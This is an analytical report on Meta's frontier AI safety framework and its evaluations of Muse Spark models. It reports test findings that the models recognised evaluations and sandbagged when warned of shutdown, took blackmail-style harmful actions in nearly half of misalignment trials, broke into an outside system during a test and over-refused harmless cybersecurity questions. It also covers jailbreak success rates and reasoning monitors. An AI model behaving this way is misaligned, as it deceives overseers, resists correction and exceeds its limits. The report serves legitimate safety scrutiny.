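Meta says it will publish a report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which need not mean before people start using the model. It may also try a model on a small percentage of its users first, after only a preliminary assessment. On a service as large as WhatsApp, that could be millions of people.

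For models that Meta uses only internally, it plans to give summaries of risk reports to "relevant authorities" as appropriate, so the public may never see them. Meta also promised to publish a model spec, which describes how its models should behave, including whether they accept being shut down. It said it would test how closely each model follows the spec.

### Loss of control as a new domain

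Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems with significant power in the real world, and cannot feasibly regain that ability. It concentrates on two failures that many of the possible resulting disasters would share, rather than trying to list the disasters themselves. The failures are that developers can no longer tell how a system will behave before they deploy it, and that they can no longer monitor it while it works.

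This departs from the rest of the policy, which begins with a catastrophic harm. A company that can no longer test its models properly has not yet hurt anyone, but Meta reasons that a system outside human control would eventually stop performing as intended and do serious damage. The approach is sensible because engineers can measure whether a monitor is broken, whereas nobody can describe the final disaster precisely enough to test for it.

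Meta runs the tests in two stages. It first checks for basic abilities, such as completing software work that would take a professional at least two hours, changing behavior during an evaluation, or pursuing a second task without harming the first. If a model has any of these, Meta runs harder and more realistic tests. Some test whether the model can do the research of a senior engineer, and others test whether it can deceive the people and systems checking it. If Meta can't rule out that the model is evading detection, it treats the model as having that ability. If a model seems able to contribute to a loss of control, Meta analyzes it further, including through a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough), before deciding whether it is high or critical.

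Meta also watches for AI research speeding up too fast for Meta's testing to keep pace. Its suggested sign is that models repeatedly reach the top scores on new benchmarks in several fields within six months of the benchmarks' publication. This is one of the more useful measures in the framework because anyone can check it.

Some dangers cannot yet lead Meta to rate a model high or critical. Meta calls them emerging threats that need better methods. They include two of the best-known fears about AI, which are that a model will copy its own weights to another computer or acquire money and computing power for itself, and that people will gradually lose oversight as they come to rely on AI and forget how to do the work. Attacks using robots and drones are in the same category. So are radiological and nuclear weapons, because Meta reasons that an attacker's main obstacle is getting the material,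 not the knowledge.

### The numerical criteria

In 2025 Meta declined to set numerical cut-offs, but its 2026 framework includes several. Nearly all are given as examples, and Meta reserves the right to change them.

**Hacking.** Meta begins with simple capture-the-flag challenges, each with a single target and few defenses. It measures pass@10, the chance that a model solves a challenge at least once in ten independent tries. A model that scores below 75 percent in every category is moderate or lower for this purpose. If it reaches 75 percent in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and will not deploy it in the planned form until harder tests are complete. (One line of the framework seems to state this rule backward, but the surrounding lines make the intention clear.)

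The bar is lower than it sounds. If a model has a chance p of solving a challenge on one try, its chance of failing ten times in a row is (1 − p)^10. A score of 75 percent means that this chance has fallen to 25 percent:

(1 − p)^10 = 0.25, so p = 1 − 0.25^(1/10) ≈ 0.13

A model that succeeds on about 13 percent of its tries can therefore reach the threshold if all the challenges in a category are equally hard. That is the lowest average success rate that can reach it. A model that always solves three quarters of the challenges and never solves the rest also scores 75 percent, but its average success rate on a single try is 75 percent.

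A low bar is right for a first screen, because an attacker who fails nine times can try a tenth. For the second round, Meta's two examples of a high-risk result are completing an attack on a realistic corporate network without setting off standard defenses and producing working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software. Meta describes the standard as "reliable and consistent success", but it scores the network attack by pass@10 too and requires only one completed challenge. One success in ten tries may therefore be enough to count as high risk, which is a stricter rule than "reliable" suggests. Meta sets no numerical threshold for scams or for separating high risk from critical.

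**Biological weapons.** BioTIER, from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, tests whether a model refuses or safely answers requests for information that could help someone develop a biological weapon. Meta's example criteria for externally deploying a model above the moderate level require the model to refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time, and at least 40 percent of the time when testers use a typical set of techniques for getting around safeguards.

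The second figure is not very demanding, because up to 60 percent of the requests could succeed under attack and real attackers can repeat a request. If each try had an independent 60 percent chance of working, at least one of three tries would succeed about 94 percent of the time (1 − 0.4^3). Actual tries are not independent, and a model may refuse the most dangerous requests every time, so this calculation probably overstates the danger. But Meta allows for ten tries when it measures hacking ability and mentions no repeated tries for this figure. Meta treats the figures as a minimum and relies mainly on a broader requirement for strong evidence that safeguards bring the risk down to moderate.

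**Honesty and misbehavior.** A model that has passed one of the basic tests for loss of control should also score at least 40 percent on MASK and at most 50 percent on Agent Misalignment. Meta explains neither measure. MASK is a benchmark that researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, Wang's former company, released in 2025. It tests whether a model will contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure. If Meta's figure is the share of cases in which the model does not lie, a model could lie in more than half of them and still pass.

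Agent Misalignment probably refers to tests that Anthropic published in 2025, in which an AI agent could protect itself or its goal by harming its employer, for example through blackmail. If so, a model could behave harmfully in about half the trials and still meet a 50 percent limit. The temptations in these tests are deliberately extreme, so a bad score does not mean a model would blackmail half its users, but it is still hard to see why a company would be comfortable with a score just under that limit.

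The numbers are valuable mainly because outsiders can see them. If Meta lowers the 80 percent figure to 60, anyone can compare the two versions and ask why. In 2025, Meta could have applied its policy more leniently without changing the text.

### Edits that the change log leaves out

Meta rewrote the three cybersecurity outcomes. In 2025 a fully automated break-in at a well-defended company counted as a catastrophic outcome in itself, but under the 2026 revision it counts only if it causes "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss". Meta added the same condition to attacks that exploit unknown software flaws. A model that let a government read the messages of thousands of journalists might cause neither, so it could now fall outside the policy.

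The revision also made other parts of the same outcomes easier to meet. The model no longer has to automate the whole attack, and the victim needs only the security typical of its kind. Exploiting a software flaw counts even if defenders could have found and fixed it first. The scam outcome now includes extortion. How much the new condition narrows the policy depends on the word "significant", which Meta does not define. For example, a $5 million loss would be significant to a hospital but not to the national economy.

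The 2026 revision mostly widens the policy in the chemical and biological domain. The outcome about skilled groups obtaining high-impact weapons covered only biological agents in 2025 and now includes chemical ones. The revision also replaces a scenario in which amateurs could consistently carry out difficult laboratory procedures with one in which amateurs use a model to make a minor attack more harmful.

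Meta also changed what counts as "net new". In 2025 an outcome qualified only if nobody could bring it about with existing tools. Meta could therefore have removed outcomes from the list as AI models improved and became existing tools. It now asks whether people could bring about the outcome "without access to general-purpose AI", so an outcome can stay on the list however capable that AI becomes.

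The 2026 revision did not change the definition of uplift studies, in which the comparison group still has access to existing AI models. Meta does not explain which baseline it uses to decide whether a model is a material factor, so the revision only partly solves the problem of a baseline that rises with each generation of models.

The cybersecurity scenarios add a third baseline, what is feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities". Meta defines frontier AI as models that it is developing. Under that definition, the baseline would exclude Meta's new model but include every rival's model. This would make Meta's models look less dangerous, though Meta probably meant advanced AI in general.

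The 2026 revision added several stricter testing rules. Meta keeps some evaluations from the teams that train its models, so that those teams can't train a model to pass them. If it might release a model openly, Meta promises to train a copy of it in dangerous subjects to find the upper limit of its abilities, and to consider attackers who retrain the model. In 2025 Meta said only that its tests would take account of the release plan and the tools an attacker might add.

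The 2026 revision removed Meta's statement that it intended to keep releasing models openly. It still recognizes open release as an option and describes sharing weights as a source of transparency and trust. The old statement would have fit poorly with Muse Spark, which Meta released a day after the date on the framework. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called Muse Spark a closed model and a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy. Removing the statement makes the policy no more or less strict, but Meta no longer says it expects to release weights openly.

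Meta also dropped its reference to the Seoul commitments from the opening section on scope, so readers of that section no longer learn why the policy exists. The commitments still apply to Meta as a voluntary promise, and several new provisions fulfil them better than the old ones did.

### Whether the revision is more rigorous

Meta described the new framework in its announcement as "significantly updated and more rigorous". It said the revision broadened the range of risks the company evaluates and strengthened its deployment decisions. It also said the same standards would apply to open models, closed models and models that outside developers use through Meta's API.

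The claim holds up on scope and disclosure. Meta can no longer exclude a dangerous model from the policy because it only matches a rival's, and it has to explain its ratings. The wider test for critical risk also supports the claim, since it covers harm that could occur before a release. Critics can check far more under these provisions than they could in 2025.

The argument that the revision is weaker mainly concerns how Meta handles models internally. The 2025 policy let only a small number of experts use a critical-risk model, and the revision replaces that limit with controls of unspecified strength. The default is also no longer to stop development but to continue under certain conditions, one of which is undefined. These conditions may lead to the same result on paper, but a manager with an expensive training run under way will find it easier to argue that a risk is acceptable than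 that "stop" means something else. The person who would decide is also responsible for releasing the model.

The revision seems stricter overall but weaker in two places. Meta could fix both without giving up any of its stated goals by restoring a limit on the number of people with access to critical models and replacing "acceptable levels" in the table with the "moderate or lower" standard it already uses a page later.

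### The framework named in October 2026

Meta seems to have renamed the policy again within about six months. It launched its Muse Wonder models on 12 October, according to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026). At the launch, Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) said that the company trains, evaluates and releases its most capable models under a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", but did not explain how that framework relates to the April one.

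The ratings appear to be the same. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) describes a model card that covers the same three domains and still uses a high-risk threshold and the phrase "moderate or lower". Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models* lists radiological and nuclear misuse among the dangers that Meta says its safeguards address. In April those were only emerging risks, so the policy's substance may have changed. But Meta can have safeguards against a danger without rating it, so this is weak evidence that Meta rewrote the policy, and it remains unclear whether anything but the name changed.

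## Which models Meta released openly and which it kept closed

Meta published the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025, but a year later it kept those of its next major model, Muse Spark, closed. In August 2026 it returned to open releases, first with a small model and then with an older version of Muse Spark, while its most capable models stayed closed. Commercial motives seem to explain most of this pattern. The safety framework may have ruled out some open releases, but probably ones that Meta did not want to make anyway.

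### What Meta said about open models

In his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them, and that Meta needed access to a leading model that no competitor could restrict. He also pointed out that giving Llama away cost Meta little because, unlike the companies with closed models, it did not rely on selling access to AI for revenue. This last argument would hold only as long as Meta did not start selling access itself.

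Meta still called open-sourcing AI "essential" when it published its first safety framework in February 2025. Two months later, it released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick with open weights, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable*.

Zuckerberg sounded more cautious at the end of July 2025, a month after he created Meta Superintelligence Labs. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that the company should share the benefits of superintelligence as broadly as possible, but that it would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because of new safety concerns. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to release less. Zuckerberg's statement was a change in emphasis, since Meta had already accepted in the 2025 framework that some models could be too dangerous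 to publish.

The emphasis changed again on 10 August 2026, when Zuckerberg, in *The Future is for Everyone*, called a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and objected to the idea that AI is so dangerous that only a few institutions should control it. He told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks other people were discussing.

In 2025 Zuckerberg treated safety as a reason to withhold some model weights, but in 2026 mainly as a reason to release them. Both views can be right because they concern different dangers. An open model might help a terrorist and also make it harder for a government to monopolize AI. Someone has to decide which danger matters more for a particular model, and the framework's ratings cover only misuse, so a model that could help an amateur make a weapon would get the same rating however widely its release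 spread power.

Zuckerberg's essay also doesn't commit Meta to opening its best models. According to Axios, he wants everyone to have "free or affordable access" to Meta's tools, and a closed model in WhatsApp can provide that. But Meta could change or withdraw the model, which would make Meta one of the few powerful institutions he warns about.

### The models and their terms

When Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, the public could use it only through the Meta AI app and website. Meta planned to add it to its other apps and smart glasses within weeks. It also offered selected partners a private preview through an API, which lets other companies' software use the model. In *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, Kahn (2026) observed that this limited access made Muse Spark even more proprietary than rivals' paid models.

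Over the summer Meta began to compete for those rivals' customers. According to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, it undercut most of them with Muse Spark 1.1, and Zuckerberg complained that other laboratories' prices had "very high margins". The article notes that Meta can subsidize its models with advertising revenue, which companies that rely on API fees and subscriptions can't do.

Version 1.2 followed in early August, also with closed weights. DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* reports that developers paid $0.10 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) if they let Meta train future models on their prompts and the model's answers, and $1.25 otherwise. The discount suggests that Meta highly valued this data, which it can't collect from people who run a model on their own machines.

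On 10 August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a laptop. It has 30 billion parameters and a permissive Apache 2.0 license, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta built it by distillation, training it to imitate Muse Spark's outputs. DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Glimmer* reports that Meta assessed Glimmer under the 2026 framework and concluded that it was not frontier AI.

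The same day, Meta promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as the company's most advanced model on the market at the time. Meta released the weights on 15 October, three days after launching two newer models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. In the launch announcement, it compared Wonder Full with Muse Spark 1.3, a newer version of Spark.

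Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the opened model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. It can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers, so a small company or a hobbyist could use it without a data center. The license is more restrictive than Glimmer's. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, a business with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Meta before it can sell access to the model through an API.

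| Model | Date | Weights | Who could use it at release | Place in Meta's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | April 2025 | Open | Anyone, by download | The best Meta had released; the larger Behemoth was only a preview |
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Closed | Users of the Meta AI app and website; selected API partners | First model from MSL and Meta's new flagship |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | Closed | Paying API customers | Improved flagship |
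| Muse Spark 1.2 | Early August 2026 | Closed until 15 October | Paying API customers; users of Muse Code, Meta's coding tool | Improved flagship |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | Open | Anyone, under Apache 2.0 | Small model derived from Muse Spark |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October 2026 | Closed | API customers and Muse Code users | Above the Muse Spark models |
| Muse Wonder Full | 12 October 2026 | Closed | Muse Code subscribers; no public API | Most capable |
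| Muse Spark Open (version 1.2) | 15 October 2026 | Open | Anyone, by download, with limits on commercial use | Below both Wonder models |

### The reasons for keeping Muse Spark closed

Meta gave its clearest pre-launch safety reason in Zuckerberg's July 2025 letter, which came more than eight months before the launch and was about superintelligence in general. That reason doesn't fit Muse Spark well, since *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, ranks the model fourth on a broad index of model ability, behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. But those three models were also closed, so publishing Muse Spark's weights could still have given attackers something new.

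At the launch, Meta suggested that the closed weights were temporary. Zuckerberg wrote that the Muse family would include "new open source models", according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). The company also hoped to open later versions of Muse Spark. Kahn's account of the launch covers the model's safety tests at some length but does not cite them as a reason for withholding the weights.

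Wang gave a more direct explanation in October, six months after the decision. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, he said Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. The article relays a Bloomberg interview, so "security" may have been "safety" in the original. The remark is weak evidence of what Wang was thinking in April, because he was describing a general rule just after the launch of Muse Wonder. It is unclear why performance would be a reason to keep weights private, though he might have meant that a very large model works best on Meta's own computers.

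Outsiders offered commercial explanations after the launch. *Life After Llama* suggested that Meta was positioning itself to compete for business customers. In August, *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, from the analyst firm Constellation Research, described the closed phase as an attempt to chase Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither article appears to be based on access to Meta's deliberations. But the motive may have predated the articles, and Meta's next steps support their explanations. Within about three months it was selling Muse Spark through an API, which removed one of the main reasons Zuckerberg had given in 2024 for releasing Llama openly.

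### How closing a model changes the safety decision

Suppose a model answers all of 100 dangerous questions about making a pathogen, and its developer adds a filter that blocks 95 of the answers. If people can reach the model only through the developer's service, an attacker gets five answers and may lose their account while trying for more.

If the developer instead publishes the weights, an attacker can run the model without the filter and get all 100 answers. The open model's residual risk is about as high as its risk before safeguards. The closed model's residual risk is much lower, so a high initial rating doesn't rule out releasing it. Meta can therefore apply identical standards to both kinds of release, as it says it does, and still find that a model meets them only if its weights stay closed.

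The order of the tests matters a great deal for Muse Spark Open. Meta said it gave the open version additional safety training because open weights raise their own concerns, and that the model met the framework's thresholds for release. But users can undo such training, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes tools that Meta supplied with the model for training it further. These tools have many legitimate uses, such as teaching the model a company's own programming language, but they are also roughly what someone would need to remove its refusals.

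If Meta found the risk moderate even without the extra training, none of this is a problem, and the training is a sensible precaution against casual misuse. If the risk was moderate only because of the training, Meta would have to show that the training withstands a serious attempt to reverse it. In its announcement, Meta refers to "strong safeguards" but does not say whether they withstood such an attempt.

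### Whether safety or business came first

The final text of the 2026 framework probably did not lead Meta to keep Muse Spark closed. It is dated one day before the launch, when Meta must already have been preparing to put the model in its apps and let partners try it. Earlier drafts could have influenced the plan, as could the 2025 framework, which also barred the release of a high-risk model. If tests had shown that Muse Spark was dangerous without safeguards, either version should have stopped Meta from publishing the weights. Meta had no need to test that limit, because it was already building a closed product.

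Meta's return to open releases is harder to explain by safety alone. It opened version 1.2 after keeping the original closed, although later versions are normally more capable and so, other things being equal, more dangerous. The marginal risk of an open release may have fallen because, as Nolan reported in August, open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot were getting close to the American frontier. That would be a respectable reason for waiting six months, but Meta did not give it in the October announcement, and competition from the same Chinese models was also a reason to release openly.

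Zuckerberg gave that reason openly in his August essay, urging the US government to remove the "hurdles" facing American open models so that they could beat foreign ones. He argued that delaying American releases by even a month could endanger the country's lead. Khaleej Times' *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026), an AFP report, notes that lenient US rules for open models would also help Meta against OpenAI and Anthropic. Nolan suggested that Meta also wanted to regain momentum and reassure investors. Constellation Research thought Meta was responding to customers who wanted cheaper models under their own control.

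Caution and commercial interest could each explain why Meta opens old models while selling new ones, but the terms of access fit the commercial explanation better. A revenue limit in a license stops a large cloud company from undercutting Meta with Meta's own model, but a criminal can ignore it. Muse Wonder costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Free Press Journal. Meta would struggle to charge that much if other companies could host the same weights.

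Meta's announcement of the open version of Muse Spark 1.2 is also a concern, because Zuckerberg publicly committed the company to it more than nine weeks before the release. If the extra safety training and final tests took place during those weeks, as seems likely, the people running them knew that a bad result would embarrass the chief executive. They could still have delayed the release or reported a problem, and the wait was longer than the "coming weeks" that Axios reported in August might suggest. But a company that wants its tests to decide whether it opens a model should finish them before promising to open it.

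Zuckerberg offered a partial remedy in August, when he said that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models met them. This could give someone other than Wang real influence over open-weight releases, where mistakes are hardest to undo. Its value depends on whether the board reviews a model before Meta announces the release, and on whether directors will refuse Zuckerberg, who controls a majority of the shareholder votes that elect them. Meta did not mention the board when it announced Muse Spark Open.

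## How Meta applied the framework to its models

Meta published much more about its safety tests in 2026 than in 2025. Between April and July, it reported on three Muse Spark models and rated each high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. It released all three after judging that safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate or lower. The published numbers mostly support those decisions. There is less evidence about how the models behave when nobody is testing them and how Meta controls them before release. In August, Meta disclosed that one of the models had broken into an outside company's systems during a test.

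### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, two months after its first framework, but did not publish a risk rating for it. In the model card, Meta described testing whether the models could help people plan or carry out chemical and biological attacks, but gave no results. For hacking, it described threat scenarios and the skills a model would need for them, much as the framework prescribes. It concluded that Llama 4 was unlikely to enable a catastrophe through hacking, but published no scores.

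The hacking section suggests that Meta followed at least part of the framework's method. It doesn't show that anyone formally rated Llama 4 as moderate risk, which was the condition for publishing its weights. Meta didn't publish a rating, but the 2025 policy didn't require it to.

Meta published some scores a year later, when it used Llama 4 Maverick as a comparison in its report on Muse Spark. Maverick scored zero on three of five computational biology tasks and 26.1 percent on a test of practical virology, about half the newer models' scores. Those results fit a moderate rating. But Maverick also scored 85.9 percent on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, while experts who took part of that test scored about 60 percent. Meta may have had a good reason to discount this result, because producing a pathogen takes much more than knowing facts about it. Since anyone could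 download Llama 4 and remove its safeguards, Meta should have given the reason at the time.

### Muse Spark and chemical and biological weapons

Meta began by testing Muse Spark on scientific skills that both researchers and attackers would need, such as troubleshooting a failed laboratory procedure or designing DNA fragments with specialist software. Muse Spark scored 49.7 percent on the virology test, well above the expert baseline and level with OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

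Scores like these are hard to turn into a risk rating because nobody knows what level of general laboratory skill would make an attack succeed. Meta therefore worked with Faculty, a British AI company, on 44 tasks that would normally stop or slow an attacker. Fifteen involved chemical agents, 16 biological agents, and 13 practical matters such as planning and secrecy. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task. Meta called a model "possibly enabling" on a task if its answers earned at least half the points on average, and "likely enabling" if they earned at least 70 percent.

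Meta reports that Muse Spark was at least possibly enabling on 10 of the 15 chemical tasks and 12 of the 13 practical ones. Meta's chart shows it reaching the same level on 8 of the 16 biological tasks, although the text gives 53 percent. Meta tested a version of the model with most of its safety training left out and instructed it not to refuse. A second group of consultants read some of the answers and agreed that the model could lower barriers for attackers. Meta concluded that it could not rule out a substantial contribution to a threat scenario and rated the model high.

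The percentages make the results look more precise than they are. Experts disagreed about which mistakes would ruin an attack, so Meta left these "critical failures" out of the scores. A plan could therefore score 70 percent and still contain an error that made it useless. Meta also used another AI model to grade the answers. On the other hand, Muse Spark had no internet access or other tools, and Meta expects a model with them to do significantly better. Given errors in both directions, "high" was the sensible rating.

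To its credit, Meta rated Muse Spark high even though an open-weight model, which Meta did not name, did about as well on the 44 tasks. The 2026 framework leaves the baseline for comparison unclear, so Meta could have argued that attackers already had an equivalent model and that Muse Spark therefore added little.

Meta did not fully assess the third outcome in this domain, the development of biological weapons with new capabilities. It said the outcome was less relevant to a chatbot without an API and that it would complete the assessment when a future deployment required it.

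### Whether the safeguards worked

Meta's main public evidence for lowering the rating from high to moderate is how often Meta AI, the assistant built on Muse Spark, refuses dangerous requests. On BioTIER, a set of 501 such requests about biology, it refused 98.0 percent, compared with 95.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and about 75 percent for GPT-5.4. When Meta repeated the requests using five standard techniques for getting around refusals, the assistant refused more than 92 percent of the time with each one. These results exceed the framework's example minimums of 80 and 40 percent, respectively.

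A determined attacker would try more than five fixed techniques. In a separate test, Meta had another AI model converse with Muse Spark and adapt its tactics to the answers. The attacks succeeded 44.6 percent of the time, compared with 37.6 percent for GPT-5.4 and 31.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. That test covered all kinds of forbidden content, and Meta ran it on the model without Meta AI's extra filters, so the success rate for questions about pathogens in Meta AI could be far lower. For chemical and biological requests, Meta reports results only for the fixed techniques and says it may investigate adaptive attacks later.

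Meta also watches for users who keep trying and for suspicious patterns over time. It reasonably withholds the details so that attackers can't exploit them, but this means outsiders can check only part of the argument that the remaining risk is moderate.

These safeguards make Meta AI much less useful to some legitimate users, such as vaccine researchers. SecureBio, the organization behind BioTIER, labeled some questions in the virology test as ones a public chatbot should refuse. Meta AI refused 86.7 percent of them, compared with 8.6 percent for GPT-5.4. In its default mode, Meta AI also refused 30.3 percent of harmless cybersecurity questions, nearly three times the rate of the underlying model. Meta seems to have chosen caution even though it made the product less useful.

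### Muse Spark and hacking

Muse Spark exceeded the 75 percent limit in the framework's first screen for hacking ability, which made harder tests necessary. It solved 86.4 percent of Meta's own 198 capture-the-flag challenges within ten tries, and in one category it succeeded 95.9 percent of the time on a single try.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, ran the harder tests. Muse Spark solved 19 of 27 tasks that each required one complex step of an attack. Irregular then gave the model ten scenarios in which it had to break into a network, move between machines and reach a final target. It made 20 attempts at each scenario and completed none. It often completed the initial reconnaissance and sometimes got into the first machine, but it could not move further through the network. Meta rated the hacking risk as moderate. This follows from the framework, whose example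 of a high-risk result is a completed attack on a realistic corporate network.

A company can make its model look harmless by testing it with poor tools or too little time. Meta guarded against this on CyberGym, a benchmark in which models try to trigger flaws in real open-source software, by also running Claude Opus 4.6 in its own test setup. Claude succeeded 72.2 percent of the time, above the 66.6 percent Anthropic had reported, so the setup was good enough to bring out a strong model's abilities. Muse Spark's lower score of 43.5 percent therefore probably reflects a weaker model.

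CyberGym tests only part of the framework. Making a program crash shows that a flaw is real, but the framework's other example of high risk is working code that exploits a critical flaw, which is harder to produce. None of the hacking tests Meta listed for Muse Spark directly measured the ability to write such code for widely used software. Meta added a benchmark called ExploitGym in July.

Charlemagne Labs tested how well Muse Spark could keep up a scammer's deception over several messages. It scored 57.3 out of 100, slightly ahead of four open-weight models. Meta judged the difference too small to matter, citing Charlemagne Labs' analysis that persuasion is not the main obstacle for scammers. Muse Spark complied with 68.8 percent of requests to play the scammer without the assistant's filters, and with less than half a percent when the filters were on.

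### Loss of control and a model that recognized tests

Meta rated Muse Spark moderate or lower for loss of control, mainly because the model was not good enough at long, independent work. It solved 42.9 percent of a set of software tasks that would take a professional more than an hour, below the threshold of about 50 percent at which Meta would start to become concerned. In machine-learning competitions, it earned a medal 15.8 percent of the time, against a threshold of 60 percent. It also struggled to pursue a hidden goal without doing noticeably worse at its main task.

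Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, found that Muse Spark had the highest rate of "evaluation awareness" Apollo had yet observed, meaning that the model often recognized that it was being tested. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its scores may not predict how it will treat real users. Apollo said its results could neither confirm nor rule out that this awareness had changed Muse Spark's behavior.

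Meta searched Muse Spark's written reasoning for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. It found them in 19.8 percent of cases on public benchmarks, 2.0 percent on Meta's internal benchmarks, and at most 2.1 percent on the chemical and biological tests. Meta also found evidence that awareness of being tested had affected the model's behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations. Those three did not measure dangerous capabilities or influence the decision to launch.

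That last figure is less reassuring than it looks, because a model can detect a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. When Meta asked Muse Spark directly whether a chemical or biological task was part of an evaluation, it answered correctly 33.1 percent of the time. Its written reasoning can't show whether it had already detected signs of a test or only considered the question when Meta asked.

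Meta also tested whether Muse Spark would deliberately do badly on a dangerous task to appear safer. When Meta told it to, its scores fell by about 32 percentage points. An automated monitor that read its reasoning caught more than 90 percent of these cases. In another experiment, Meta warned the model that it might be restricted or shut down if it knew too much, but did not ask for poor answers. Its scores fell by about 4 percent on average, and the drop was statistically significant in two of six sets of questions. Meta called this emerging evidence of strategic behavior.

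The effect is small, and Muse Spark's normal scores were close to those of comparable models, so those scores probably did not understate its ability by much. Higher scores would not have changed the chemical and biological rating, which was already high. The risk of a false result was greater for hacking and loss of control, which Meta rated lower because the scores were weak.

Muse Spark came closest to one of Meta's published limits on the Agentic Misalignment test, where it took harmful actions in 47.7 percent of trials and Meta's example limit was 50 percent. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 took no harmful actions, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took them in 51.4 percent of trials. Meta had tested versions of Muse Spark throughout training and dated the framework one day before the model's launch, so its staff may have known roughly what the model scored when they chose a limit just above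 it. There is no proof that they did, but two rivals scored zero, so a much stricter limit was achievable.

### Muse Spark Contemplating and Muse Spark 1.1

Muse Spark Contemplating has several copies of the model work together on a difficult question. In its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta again rated the model's risk before safeguards as high only for chemical and biological weapons. It reran only the tests whose results better reasoning might change, and skipped the hacking tests that require tools because people could use Contemplating only through a chat window.

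This was a defensible shortcut for the decision to deploy, because the framework allows Meta to test a model with the tools its users will have. It was a weaker assessment of the model itself, because a Meta employee or someone who stole the model would not be limited to the chat window, and the 2026 framework is supposed to cover harm that could occur before a release. Meta argued that the extra copies would not make the model meaningfully better at hacking for the same amount of computing, but it reported no test of this.

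Muse Spark 1.1 was a bigger step because Meta sold it to outside developers, who could connect it to their own tools. In its report of 9 July 2026, Meta kept the high rating for chemical and biological weapons and added that it could not rule out high risk for hacking. The model solved 92.9 percent of the challenges in Cybench, a public capture-the-flag benchmark, on a single try, up from 65.4 percent for the original Muse Spark three months earlier. It completed at least one of Irregular's multi-stage attacks, but its success rate was only 0.5 percent, against 26.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

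The table compares the three models with some of the framework's example criteria. All ratings in the table are from before Meta applied safeguards. With safeguards, Meta rated every model moderate or lower in every domain.

| Measure | Framework's example criterion | Muse Spark | Muse Spark Contemplating | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological risk | None | High | High | High |
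| Hacking risk | None | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | High not ruled out |
| Loss-of-control risk | None | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| Refusals on BioTIER | At least 80% | 98.0% | 95.4% | 97.7% |
| Capture-the-flag challenges | Harder tests if a model solves 75% in any category within ten tries | Limit reached | Not retested | Limit reached |
| Multi-stage network attacks | One success within ten tries may count as high | 0% of attempts | Not retested | 0.5% of attempts |
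| Honesty on MASK | At least 40% | 89.1% | 82.5% | 95.7% |
| Harmful actions on Agentic Misalignment | At most 50% | 47.7% | Not in the scorecard | 1.1% |

Muse Spark 1.1 resisted manipulation much better than its predecessor. In Meta's updated test, the success rate of attacks on the model's refusals fell from 25.2 percent to 0.5 percent. Harmful actions on Agentic Misalignment fell from 47.7 percent to 1.1 percent. Better training is the most likely explanation, but the model's score on a test of situational awareness, or how well it understands its own circumstances, also rose from 29.3 to 55.1. This may make it better at recognizing artificial scenarios, so some of the improvement could be a change in how it behaves during tests.

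The report also leaves open a gap from April, when Meta postponed a full assessment of new kinds of biological weapon. Meta said then that skill with specialist biology software mattered most when people could connect a model to it, for example through an API. Muse Spark 1.1 had an API, yet Meta's summary of the model's rating again refers only to the first two chemical and biological outcomes. Because Meta had already rated the model high, the full assessment could have changed the rating only if it had pointed to critical risk, but it might also have shown that the model needed different safeguards.

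### The open models and later versions

The framework requires a preparedness report only for frontier models, so Meta did not have to write one for Muse Glimmer, which it had concluded was not a frontier model. It is unclear whether Meta retrained a copy of Glimmer to be dangerous and then tested it. Such a test would have been useful because Meta distilled Glimmer from a model it had rated high for chemical and biological weapons, though a small model usually picks up only part of a larger one's ability.

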